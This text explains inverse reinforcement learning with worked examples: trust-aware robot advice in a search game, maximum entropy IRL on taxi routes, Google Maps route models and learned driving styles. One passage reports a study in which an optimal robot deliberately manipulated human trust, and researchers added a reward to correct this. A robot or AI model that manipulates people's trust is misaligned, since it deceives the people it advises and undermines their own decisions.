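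To act, a robot must reduce this distribution to one estimate. Ramachandran and Amir recommended the mean, which has the smallest expected squared error. The robot can then plan as though the mean were the true reward, as in the final round of the office-supplies game. The single most probable reward is a worse summary when the posterior has several peaks. Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm chooses this most probable reward when the prior concentrates near zero, the observer knows the person's whole policy, and that policy is optimal.

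The calculation is easy with one unknown weight, because w has only 101 possible values in steps of 0.01 and the robot can update all of them after every site. With six attributes whose weights sum to one, the same steps give nearly 97 million combinations. Ramachandran and Amir avoided listing every combination by using a random walk that moves between neighbouring rewards and spends more time at the more probable ones. Their method needs only the ratio of two probabilities at each step, and it recalculates the best policy only when a change of reward makes another action better. In their tests on simulated agents, it recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

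### What following advice reveals

The participants in the search mission were responding to advice, which changes the likelihood. A student who sends in the armoured robot after the robot has recommended it may care a lot about health or may just trust the robot. Bhat and Shi allow for both. With trust t, a number between 0 and 1, the person accepts the recommendation outright with probability t. Otherwise they decide for themselves by the noisy-rational rule, which leads them to the recommended action with probability q. Altogether,

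P(follow) = t + (1 − t)q, and P(refuse) = (1 − t)(1 − q).

Suppose the chance of a threat is 70%, the robot recommends protection, and t is 0.8. For simplicity, suppose also that w is either about 0.67 or about 0.51. With the costs above and a rationality coefficient of 1, the more cautious person would choose protection unprompted with probability of about 0.8, and the other person with probability of about 0.2.

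| Response | Likelihood if w is 0.67 (q = 0.8) | Likelihood if w is 0.51 (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 |
| Refuses | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

If both weights were equally likely beforehand, following raises the probability of the cautious weight from 0.5 to 0.96/(0.96 + 0.84), or 0.53. Refusing lowers it to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2. Obedience from a trusting person is therefore very weak evidence about their weights. If trust stayed the same, ten acts of obedience would not quite cancel one refusal.

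The refusal favours the lower weight by 4 to 1 whatever the level of trust, because the factor (1 − t) is the same for both candidates. In this example, a robot that considers both weights equally likely should expect one refusal in ten. Higher trust makes refusals rarer, so a robot that earns more trust will usually learn more slowly.

If the robot left trust out of the calculation, it would mistake the effect of its own advice for the person's preference. It would count each time the person followed its advice as 4 to 1 evidence for the cautious weight. After five in a row it would be 99.9% sure of that weight, whereas the correct figure with t at 0.8 is 66%.

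The robot must also estimate t, and the students helped by reporting their trust on a slider after every site. The model describes trust with a Beta distribution, which is standard for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average of α/(α + β). A good recommendation adds a fixed amount to α, and a bad one adds a fixed amount to β. Suppose a person starts with α = 8 and β = 2, an average trust of 0.8, and a good recommendation adds 1 to α while a bad one adds 2 to β. A good first recommendation raises the average to 0.82, and a bad one lowers it to 0.67. The starting values and the two amounts differ from person to person.

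A recommendation counts as good if, given what was actually inside, it earned at least as much reward as the alternative would have, measured by the person's own weights. In the model, the weights therefore affect both what the person chooses and how they judge the robot.

The model of human behaviour also affects how honest the robot's advice is. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Guo, Shi and Yang studied a model in which people who distrust the robot tend to do the opposite of what it recommends. The optimal robot then deliberately manipulated trust, and the researchers had to add a reward for gaining trust to correct this. In the search mission's model, a person who rejects the advice follows their own preferences instead. According to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), this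 removes the incentive to manipulate trust as long as the robot and the person have the same weights.

### Three robots and two starting points

Cooperative IRL treats the person's reward as the correct one by definition. Bhat and Shi instead gave the robot weights of its own and tested what happens when it keeps or replaces them. They compared three strategies:

- The non-learner assumes that the person has the same weights as the robot.
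- The non-adaptive learner infers the person's weights and uses them to predict what the person will do and how their trust will change, but it still plans its recommendations with its own fixed weights.
- The adaptive learner infers the person's weights and adopts them.

The non-adaptive learner makes it possible to tell whether any benefit comes from knowing the weights or from acting on them.

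The participants were 54 students at the University of Michigan. Each completed three missions, one with each strategy, in an order balanced across participants. For the 30 students in the first experiment, the robot started with an informed prior, made by running the algorithm on data from earlier players of the same game and averaging the results. This prior leaned towards saving health. For the other 24, the robot started with a uniform prior, in which every weight from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

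| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform prior, 24 students** | | | |
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.17 | 28.67 | 35.62 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.18 | 39.82 | 31.13 |
| Team performance | 45.86 | 49.11 | 51.60 |
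| **Informed prior, 30 students** | | | |
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.03 | 35.27 | 36.00 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.87 | 34.45 | 39.03 |
| Team performance | 61.47 | 60.25 | 55.83 |

With the uniform prior, adapting to the person improved every measure except team performance, which did not differ significantly. By the end of the mission, average trust in the two fixed robots had fallen to about a third, while trust in the adaptive one was 0.64. Students also found the adaptive robot less frustrating. The non-adaptive learner did barely better than the non-learner, so learning someone's weights helped little unless the robot acted on them.

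With the informed prior, adapting brought no benefit. The only significant difference among the three strategies was that participants intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the robot less predictable. That is possible, but the difference could also be due to chance. They tested seven measures, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 30%.

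A University of Michigan press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), called the study the first to demonstrate that both trust and team performance improve when a robot adapts. The data support the claim about trust when the robot has no good prior. For performance, the significant increase was in the students' own impression of how well they had done.

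The performance score adds the percentage of health left and the percentage of time left, each multiplied by the weight the student had stated for it on a slider before the mission. A student who put 0.7 on health and finished with 60% of their health and 30% of the time would score 42 + 9 = 51. Bhat and colleagues suggest that there was no clear gain because the screen showed the drone's estimate and the search times with and without the armoured robot, which was usually enough for students to make their own decisions. Students acted much the same whichever robot advised them, and only the adaptive one learned to match their behaviour.

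If that is right, much of the extra agreement came from the robot recommending what the student would have done anyway. This may still be useful because it lowered the students' workload, but that is a different benefit from better decisions. A task in which people depended on the robot's advice would better test whether using their weights makes a team more effective.

The experiments also do not show how accurately the robot inferred the weights. The students' stated preferences went into the performance score, but no reported measure compares them with the robot's estimates. Higher trust is only indirect evidence of accuracy. The robot has two possible recommendations, so a rough estimate of w can give the right advice at most sites.

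### How bad the fixed weights were

The size of the benefit depends on what the adaptive robot was competing with. In a pilot with 12 engineering students, which also found the highest trust in the adaptive robot, Bhat and colleagues took the fixed robots' weights from the uniform prior, whose average is 0.5. On the scale used in the simulations, that is the weight at which the armoured robot is never worth sending. If the 24-student experiment used the same weights, its fixed robots were far more careless of health than most people. (The pilot's researchers were still collecting data, so the 24 students may include those 12, and the pilot should not count as an independent confirmation.)

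The non-learning robot did very well when its fixed weights came from the informed prior. Trust in it averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the adaptive robot that started from the uniform prior. The comparison is loose because the two robots were tested on different groups of students, but it suggests that most of the damage in the uniform-prior experiment came from weights that suited almost nobody, and that a good population average could fix this without any learning about individuals. Bhat and Shi note that their participants were fairly alike, which made such an average accurate. With a more varied group, a robot would have more to learn about each person.

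In their chapter, Bhat and colleagues also simulated other combinations of weights for the robot and a simulated person, and measured trust at the end of the mission. Pairing a cautious person with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, could reduce trust sharply when the chance of a threat at any site was 0.7, but reduced it much less when the chance was 0.3.

To see why, suppose the person's weight is 0.7 and the robot's is 0.3. Under the rule above, the person wants protection when the chance of a threat exceeds 43%, but the robot never recommends it. The drone's estimate is usually near 90% at a site with a threat and near 10% at one without, so the person and the robot disagree at most sites with threats and few of the others. They therefore disagree at about 7 in 10 sites on the dangerous mission and 3 in 10 on the safer one.

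An adaptive robot kept the simulated person's trust across the whole range of health weights. A robot with a fixed health weight of 0.5 did just as well when the person's weight was below 0.5, since neither weight was high enough to justify using the armoured robot, but it lost trust when the person cared more about health.

One simulated pair had matching weights and still ended with low trust. Both the person and the robot put almost all the weight on health, so the robot recommended protection nearly everywhere. On a mission with threats at 30% of sites, that recommendation looks like wasted time at the other 70%. The robot plans by expected reward, but the simulated person judges each recommendation by its outcome. The trust model also counts a recommendation as either good or bad, so a tiny loss of time lowers trust as much as a serious injury would. The simulation cannot show how often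 real people would judge good advice this harshly.

The chapter concludes that alignment matters for trust only when the risk is high. Its human experiment, in which threats were present at 57.5% of sites, supports the claim that alignment matters at high risk, but it did not include a low-risk mission.

A separate study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired risk-seeking and risk-averse people with robots that modelled their attitude to risk either correctly or incorrectly. People rated the robots with the incorrect model as less trustworthy on average, and trust in those robots declined over time.

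### Weights that change during a mission

Bhat and Shi acknowledge that their study had only two attributes and two actions, that most people could be expected to care more about health than time, and that the mission simplified real military decisions. Adding attributes mainly requires more computation. Extending the trust model to more actions is harder, because it would no longer be clear which alternative a person compares the recommendation with when judging the robot.

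The method also assumes that a person's weights stay the same. In the University of Michigan release, Bhat said the next step was to remove this assumption, and the release gives the example of someone who takes more risks when time is running out. The Bayesian update handles such a change badly because it gives choices at the first and thirty-ninth sites equal influence, so evidence of an old preference can outweigh evidence of a new one for a long time.

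*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes et al., 2020) proposed estimating the weights from short windows of recent behaviour. The method tracks gradual drift and treats a large difference between successive estimates as a sign that the person's intentions have changed. It worked in simulation, but a short window contains fewer choices, so each estimate rests on less evidence.

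Alternatively, the weights may depend on the situation in a regular way, for instance on how much health and time remain. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, learned such a rule using data from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. In simulation, the situation-dependent weights gave better trust and team performance than constant weights, especially when missions passed through a wider range of situations. The researchers had set the risk levels to bring out a difference between the two strategies, and they present the result as a starting point for a study with human participants.

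### Whether the robot should adopt the weights

Even if a robot could estimate a person's weights perfectly, it would still be unclear whether the robot should use them, because, as Bhat and colleagues point out, they may not be the best weights for the team's task. A soldier who is extremely afraid of injury might use up the time available for the search, and a robot with the same weights would encourage this. They suggest that a robot could aim for a middle ground between adopting the person's weights and ignoring them, but they do not say how to choose it.

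The search mission can't show whether the team would do better with other weights, because its performance score uses each student's own weights. A cautious student who gives up time to save health does well by definition. To find out, someone would first have to decide what the mission is for and how much an injury matters to it.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), a position paper, proposes instead that trust only has to stay high enough for the team to complete its task, a level that changes with the situation. The robot would monitor signs of trust, adjust its behaviour when trust falls too low, and hand over more control when a decision calls for a value judgement. In Bhat and Shi's game, the student already has that control at every site. A robot that acted without asking would need to recognise which decisions to hand over. The position paper outlines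 such a system but does not test it.

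## Learning drivers' trade-offs from recorded routes

In the search mission, the experimenters chose the options, displayed the odds and had only one weight to estimate. Recorded car journeys include far more choices, but researchers have none of that control over them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used such records to estimate how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh trade off different kinds of roads and turns.

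The researchers collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a road map, cut them into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or went in circles. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

The researchers modeled the road network as a Markov decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way to move from one segment to the next. The actions are deterministic, so a left turn from a given segment always leads to the same street. The destination is a state where no further cost is added. Although the destination changes from trip to trip, the researchers assumed that the weights stay the same, and they learned one set for all the drivers.

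Each road segment has a type (from interstate to local road), a speed category and a number of lanes. Each move to the next segment is straight on, left, right, hard left or hard right. A route's 22 attributes are the miles it covers in each category of road type, speed and lanes, and the number of moves of each kind. They don't include money, weather, traffic or time of day.

### Matching totals and assuming nothing else

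Abbeel and Ng had shown why a learner should match these totals. Expected cost depends only on the expected totals, so routes with the same average totals as the drivers' routes have the same expected cost, whatever the drivers' weights are. Matching the totals does not guarantee that the learner has found those weights, and the costs may differ if drivers care about something outside the list.

Matching the averages doesn't settle how often drivers take each route, because different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. Suppose three routes lead to the airport. One takes 10 minutes with 4 turns, one takes 12 minutes with 2 turns, and one takes 14 minutes with no turns. If drivers average 12 minutes and 2 turns, they may all take the middle route, half may take each of the outer two, or a third may take each of the three. An analyst who concluded that they all take the middle route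 would be claiming that drivers avoid extremes, which the averages don't support.

Ziebart and colleagues settle this with the principle of maximum entropy: among the distributions that match the averages, choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 if everyone takes the middle route, 0.69 if drivers split evenly between the outer two, and 1.10 if they divide equally among all three, so the maximum-entropy choice here is the equal three-way split.

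In general, as Shkurti, in *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics*, sets out, the task is to maximise entropy subject to two kinds of constraint: the probabilities must add up to one, and the expected total of every attribute must equal the observed average. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call the first one μ and the one for attribute i wᵢ. For a route r with totals x₁, x₂ and so on, setting the derivative with respect to P(r) to zero gives

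−log P(r) − 1 − μ − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) = 0.

The bracket is the route's cost, C(r). Solving for the probability gives

P(r) = exp(−C(r)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−C) over all the routes. The weights have turned up as the multipliers, and the result is the noisy-rational rule, with the rationality coefficient absorbed into the size of the weights. Nobody had to assume an exponential. But the derivation doesn't show that drivers choose this way. It shows which distribution adds the least to what the averages tell us, and drivers may well have habits that the averages miss.

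### One step of learning on two routes

The last step is to find the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. The slope of the average log probability with respect to each weight is the predicted total of the corresponding cost minus the observed total. For rewards, the sign is reversed. If the model predicts more turns than drivers make, drivers must dislike turns more than the current weight implies, so the weight on turns should go up.

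Suppose two of ten drivers take route A and the other eight take route B. We start with weights of 1 per minute and 0 per turn, as if drivers cared only about time. Route A then costs 10 and route B costs 12, so the model gives A a probability of 0.88.

| | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 4 |
| Route B | 12 | 1 |
| Observed average | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| Predicted average | 10.24 | 3.64 |
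| Slope (predicted minus observed) | −1.36 | 2.04 |
| Weights before the step | 1 | 0 |
| Weights after a step of 0.1 × slope | 0.86 | 0.20 |

With the new weights, the probability of route A falls to 0.75. More steps bring it down to 0.2, where the predicted and observed totals agree and the slope is zero. On a network where each turn always leads to the same road, the log probability has no local peaks below its maximum, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor answer.

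The search can, however, end on a ridge of equally good weights. In this example the totals agree whenever 3 times the weight of a turn minus 2 times the weight of a minute equals 1.39. Small steps from our starting point lead to weights of 0.48 per minute and 0.78 per turn, so a turn is worth 1.6 minutes. Starting with a weight of 2 per minute would have led to 1.17 and 1.24, making a turn worth 1.1 minutes. More drivers on the same two routes would not settle the weights, but data on a different pair of routes would. For example, if drivers split evenly over whether to spend one extra minute to avoid one turn, the two weights must be equal, which makes both 1.39.

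Recorded trips cannot determine a unique set of weights for the taxi attributes, however many are collected. Every mile counts once under road type, once under speed and once under lanes, so if we add 10 to each road-type weight and subtract 10 from each speed weight, the cost of every route stays the same. The data can determine the cost of a mile of fast four-lane interstate, but not how much of it is due to speed and how much to road type. Ziebart and colleagues' training procedure tends to keep weights small, and this determines which of the equivalent sets of weights it selects.

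Real networks have too many routes to list, so the algorithm calculates the predicted totals in two passes. The first works backwards from the destination and calculates, for every segment, the sum of exp(−C) over all routes from there to the destination. Each segment's sum is built from the sums for the possible next segments, and each next segment's share of the total is the probability that a driver takes it. The second pass starts a trip at the origin, divides it among the possible next segments according to these probabilities, and adds up the expected use of each segment. The taxi study saved more time by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

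### How well the taxi weights predicted routes

Given the start and end of each test trip, the models predicted the route.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched for 90% or more of the distance | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | n/a |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
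| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the drivers' routes better than all others by a clear margin. It performs worse when no such weights exist, which is normal with imperfect drivers. The action-by-action model, which Ramachandran and Amir used for Bayesian IRL, applies the noisy-rational rule separately at every junction. The last column means that maximum entropy gave the real routes almost three times as much probability as the action-by-action model, on a geometric average. All of maximum entropy's improvements were statistically significant.

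The gap between maximum entropy and the action-by-action model comes from how they divide probability among routes. If three routes are equally good, but one branches off at the first junction and the other two share a road before they separate, the action-by-action model gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each a third, because it makes routes of equal cost equally likely wherever they branch.

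Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights to seconds to make them easier to read, treating interstate driving as 65 miles an hour. Each additional road segment adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds whatever its length, equivalent to about 40 metres of interstate. This small penalty makes the model less likely to predict routes made up of many short streets.

The learned weights can also help infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. Bayes' rule combines how likely that partial route is for each possible destination with how often drivers go there. For example, a cab heading west is unlikely to be going to a destination in the east. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), uses the same drivers' preferences to predict the next turn, the whole route and the destination.

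### The value of travel time

Transport economists had used the same formula since the 1970s, calling it the multinomial logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed. They assume that a traveller always takes the best option, but that the analyst can't observe everything that makes it best. If the unobserved parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the exponential rule follows exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves this, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the two rules mathematically identical.

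*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, connects the recursive logit model of route choice to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The recursive logit model, which Fosgerau and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats a route as a chain of choices between road links. It gives the same form of route probabilities as maximum entropy IRL if each turn always leads to the chosen link, the trip ends at the destination, and later costs count as much as immediate ones.

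The noisy-rational and economists' readings use the same formula but explain a driver's choice of a higher-cost road differently. Under the first, the driver made a mistake. Under the second, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states explicitly, the driver had a reason that the analyst cannot see. A navigation system should correct a mistaken driver but not one with an unseen reason, and the probabilities don't show which of them it is dealing with.

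The most useful ratio of weights in this literature is the value of travel time. If the weight of a minute is 0.2 and the weight of a dollar is 0.5, a minute is worth 0.2/0.5 = 0.40 dollars, or 24 dollars an hour. A driver with these weights would pay a toll of up to 4 dollars to save ten minutes. Governments can use such figures to judge whether a new road is worth building, so economists have thought hard about when to trust them.

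Tran and colleagues list several conditions, including that the analyst must know which routes were available and that the attributes must be unrelated to the driver's unseen reasons. If the toll road is also smoother and the analyst leaves smoothness out, the analyst will overestimate how much the driver values a minute, just as leaving out the river view exaggerated the cyclist's caution. The taxi study could not estimate the value of time in dollars because its attributes did not include money.

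The transport literature also casts doubt on the equal thirds. If two of the three routes differ only in which side of one block they pass, a driver would hardly think of them as two options, and a split of 50%, 25% and 25% looks more sensible. Tran and colleagues describe a range of corrections for overlapping routes. Maximum entropy predicted the Pittsburgh trips better than the action-by-action model, but this doesn't mean it handles overlap correctly.

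### From one city to Google Maps

Each learning step requires solving the planning problem again with new weights, which is reasonable only for small problems, according to Shkurti's slides. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to a worldwide network with 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all recorded within two weeks while people were navigating with the app. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments. The attributes included predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

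The researchers made this feasible partly by training a separate model for each region and by merging segments where a driver has only one way to go. They also found a compromise between older algorithms, which they call Receding Horizon Inverse Planning:

1. Find the lowest-cost route to the destination from every segment, using a fast standard method.
2. Use these costs as a starting point for the backward pass of maximum entropy IRL, but run it for only H steps.
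3. Predict the driver's next H moves with the resulting probabilities, and assume that the driver takes the lowest-cost route after that.
4. Compare the predicted and observed use of each segment and adjust the weights, as in the taxi study.

The method reduces to maximum margin planning when H is zero, to Bayesian IRL when H is one, and to maximum entropy when H has no limit. The best setting was 10, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues hypothesize that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating those farther away. With the same cost function, the new method matched 50.3% of car trips exactly, only slightly more than the 50.1% for maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues call the new method's lead over the next-best methods significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual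 threshold of 0.05.

They also proved when the maximum entropy model fails on a network with loops. If every junction offers two ways on, the number of routes doubles with each additional segment. The sum Z is then finite only if each segment costs more than log 2, or about 0.69, so that exp(−C) shrinks faster than the number of routes grows. Otherwise, the model produces endless detours that never reach the destination.

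The model increased route accuracy by 15.9% for cars worldwide and by 24.1% for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, in the nine test cities. These are relative gains over a baseline that combined travel time with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars, the share of trips that the model matched exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Accuracy here means agreement with the route people drove, so the figures don't measure whether anyone who received the new recommendations was better off.

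### Preferences or corrections to the map

Barnes and colleagues tested several cost functions in the nine cities, including Cairo, Cologne and Manila. They used their new algorithm for all four of the learned functions below.

| Cost function | Car trips matched exactly | Two-wheeler trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
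| Weighted sum of named attributes | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network over named attributes | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate parameter for every segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and segment parameters | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, the full model gained 7.6 percentage points over the hand-set penalties. A weighted sum of named attributes, the kind of cost function from which we can read trade-off rates, gained 2.8 points. Replacing the sum with a neural network added 0.7, and the segment parameters added the other 4. These contributions depend on the order in which the parts are added. The segment parameters alone gained 6.5 points, and the neural network then added only 1. Named attributes therefore account for between a seventh and just under half of the gain.

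A segment parameter raises or lowers the cost of one stretch of road, but its value doesn't show why. Barnes and colleagues inspected some of the largest and found errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to lower the road's cost. In Spokane, the data marked a segment as drivable although posts block it, and the model learned to avoid it. The segment parameters improved the recommendations, but the ones in these examples correct for map errors rather than describe drivers' preferences.

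These examples are the extremes, and other segment parameters may reflect real preferences for attributes nobody listed, such as scenery or a feeling of safety. We can't tell from the weights how much is due to each. Either way, a segment parameter is useless for a new road, whereas a weight on unpaved miles would still apply.

A model that predicts more routes exactly can still be worse at predicting how people spread over routes. Segment parameters alone matched more real car trips exactly than the weighted sum did, but the average log probability of the trips was far worse, at −26.7 compared with −3.9. Adding the neural network brought the average to −2.9.

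### What drivers knew when they chose

Drivers who use navigation have usually seen a suggested route before setting off. Following it is weak evidence of their weights, just as obeying advice was weak evidence of a student's weights in the search mission. Tran and colleagues caution that a platform partly selects the routes in the Google data, so those routes need not show what the population prefers. Barnes and colleagues do not model the advice. The baseline matched only 43% of car trips, which suggests that drivers did not simply copy the suggested route, but the live suggestions may have differed from the baseline.

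Traffic causes a subtler problem. For engineering reasons, the Google study used travel times predicted from historical traffic instead of the times on the day. Suppose a driver usually takes a 15-minute road, hears of a jam that will add 10 minutes, and takes a 20-minute road instead to arrive sooner. In the data, the driver appears to give up 5 minutes for no reason, so the model will attribute the choice to a preference for some other feature of the longer road.

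Using the actual times would create the opposite error. A driver who hasn't heard about the jam and sits in it for 10 minutes would seem not to mind delay. The analyst needs the times the driver expected when choosing the route to infer the weight of a minute correctly, and a GPS trace doesn't contain them. If these errors were random, they might partly cancel over millions of trips, but jams tend to recur on the same roads at the same hours, so the errors may not cancel. Mistaken beliefs distort inferred weights well beyond traffic, and researchers have studied them separately.

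The size of the problem is hard to judge. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, cite earlier findings that only about 40% to 60% of travellers take the fastest route, even allowing for congestion. The others may care about something besides time or may have misjudged which route was fastest, and the figure fits both explanations equally well.

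Kim and colleagues use a neural network to estimate how costly each road link seems to a driver, based on the driver's characteristics, details of the trip and the state of traffic. In their model, the driver takes the route with the lowest perceived cost, without any random error. This makes the network hard to train, because a small change in costs usually leaves the best route unchanged and occasionally switches it to a different one, so there is no useful slope to follow. The researchers therefore change the costs slightly, solve for the best route again and use the differences as an approximate slope. They report that their method reproduces real routes better than existing models.

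Many sets of perceived costs lead to the same route, so the researchers add a penalty that keeps their estimates close to average travel times. The estimates also don't separate a driver's preferences from mistaken beliefs. If the perceived cost of a bridge is 8 minutes but crossing it takes 5, the driver may dislike bridges or may overestimate the delay. This difference doesn't matter for predicting the driver's next trip, but a route planner meant to help the driver should avoid the bridge if the driver dislikes it and give the real crossing time if the driver overestimates it.

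Tran and colleagues make a similar point with a detour around a toll road. The driver may be saving money, but may also have a child to drop off at school, drive a vehicle that can't use the toll road, or not know that the toll road is faster. The GPS may have lost its signal, or the toll road may have been congested. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the detour whichever explanation is true. Tran and colleagues propose keeping a weighted sum for attributes such as time and money, adding a neural network for whatever the sum doesn't explain, and penalizing the network for duplicating the sum. Known facts, such as closed roads, would go into the map instead of the reward function. The Nottingham gate shows why putting them in the map would help, but the complete design is still a proposal.

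Validating the weights takes more than better predictions of ordinary trips. A stronger test is to learn the weights before a toll rises or a bridge closes, then check whether they predict what drivers do afterwards. Tran and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2026, found good evidence that these methods work on large networks and with incomplete records. For instance, Zhao and Liang used taxi data from Shanghai in 2023 to predict routes to destinations that were absent from the training data. There is still limited evidence on real policy changes or on applying rewards learned on one road network to another.

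## Driving styles people show and driving styles they want

Recorded routes show where people drive, but not how closely they follow the car in front or how late they brake. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) tried to learn such habits in a simulator. Their car drove on a highway at 56 miles an hour, faster than all the other traffic. It could use three lanes or leave the road on either side, and leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Fifteen attributes described the car's lane position and its distance from the nearest car in the same lane.

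The table gives some of the learned weights for three of the styles. They are rewards, so a positive number marks something the car should seek.

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane, then the middle | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
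| Middle lane: stay there and ignore other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The learned cars visibly drove in the style of their demonstrations, and most of the weights make sense, but the details are less trustworthy. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the two weights are almost equal. The middle-lane driver never entered either of the other lanes, so the demonstration gives no reason for the learned weights to make the right lane nearly twice as bad as the left.

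Abbeel and Ng promised nothing about the weights. Their guarantee concerns performance, and it comes from a loop:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Work out the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
3. Stop when no weights give the demonstrator a margin larger than a small number, ε.

Some mixture of the listed policies then has attribute totals within ε of the demonstrator's. The taxi study relied on equal totals meaning equal performance, whatever the true weights are. The guarantee extends this to approximate matches. If no total differs by more than 0.05 and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the reward can't differ by more than 0.05, even if the learner never finds those weights.

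Because the learner only has estimates of the demonstrator's totals, Abbeel and Ng also proved that m demonstrations are enough if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of attributes, γ is the discount factor and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 15 attributes and a 5% chance of failure, coming within a tenth of the largest possible total would take about 19,000 demonstrations. The highway experiment used one per style, so the formula is very cautious.

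The guarantee concerns the car's performance under the demonstrator's own reward, and it applies equally to the nasty driver and the nice one. It is useful only to a passenger who wants what the demonstrator wanted.

### Fifteen drivers in the passenger seat

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car that drives as they do. Fifteen students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile course, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later date, they rode as passengers through parts of the course in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another participant's.

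The researchers did not tell participants that one of the styles was their own. They changed the scenery and the other cars and reordered the tasks. They also smoothed out small sideways movements, because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from its jerks. After each test, participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

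To compare the styles, Basu and colleagues gave each one a defensiveness score. They took measures such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance before an intersection and the speed in a turn, put them on a common scale and averaged them. A score of zero should roughly match the average participant, and higher scores mean more defensive driving.

| Test | Aggressive car's score | Defensive car's score | Preferred style compared with own |
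|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes when the car ahead slows, then merging back | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive on average, not significant |
| Changing lanes with a fast car approaching | −0.89 | 1.33 | Significantly more defensive |
| Left turn after stopping at a light | −1.82 | 0.77 | Significantly more defensive |
| Right turn on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

Over all four tests, people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one test, while the other six preferred their own in all four. The statistical test also appears to treat about 60 comparisons from 15 people as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

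The exception in the first test may come from the cars on offer. Both ready-made cars were more aggressive than the average participant, so even someone who picked the "defensive" car was often choosing a more aggressive style than their own. The left turn is better evidence. The aggressive car there was much further from the average than the defensive one, so random choices would have made the preferred style look more aggressive, but it looked more defensive.

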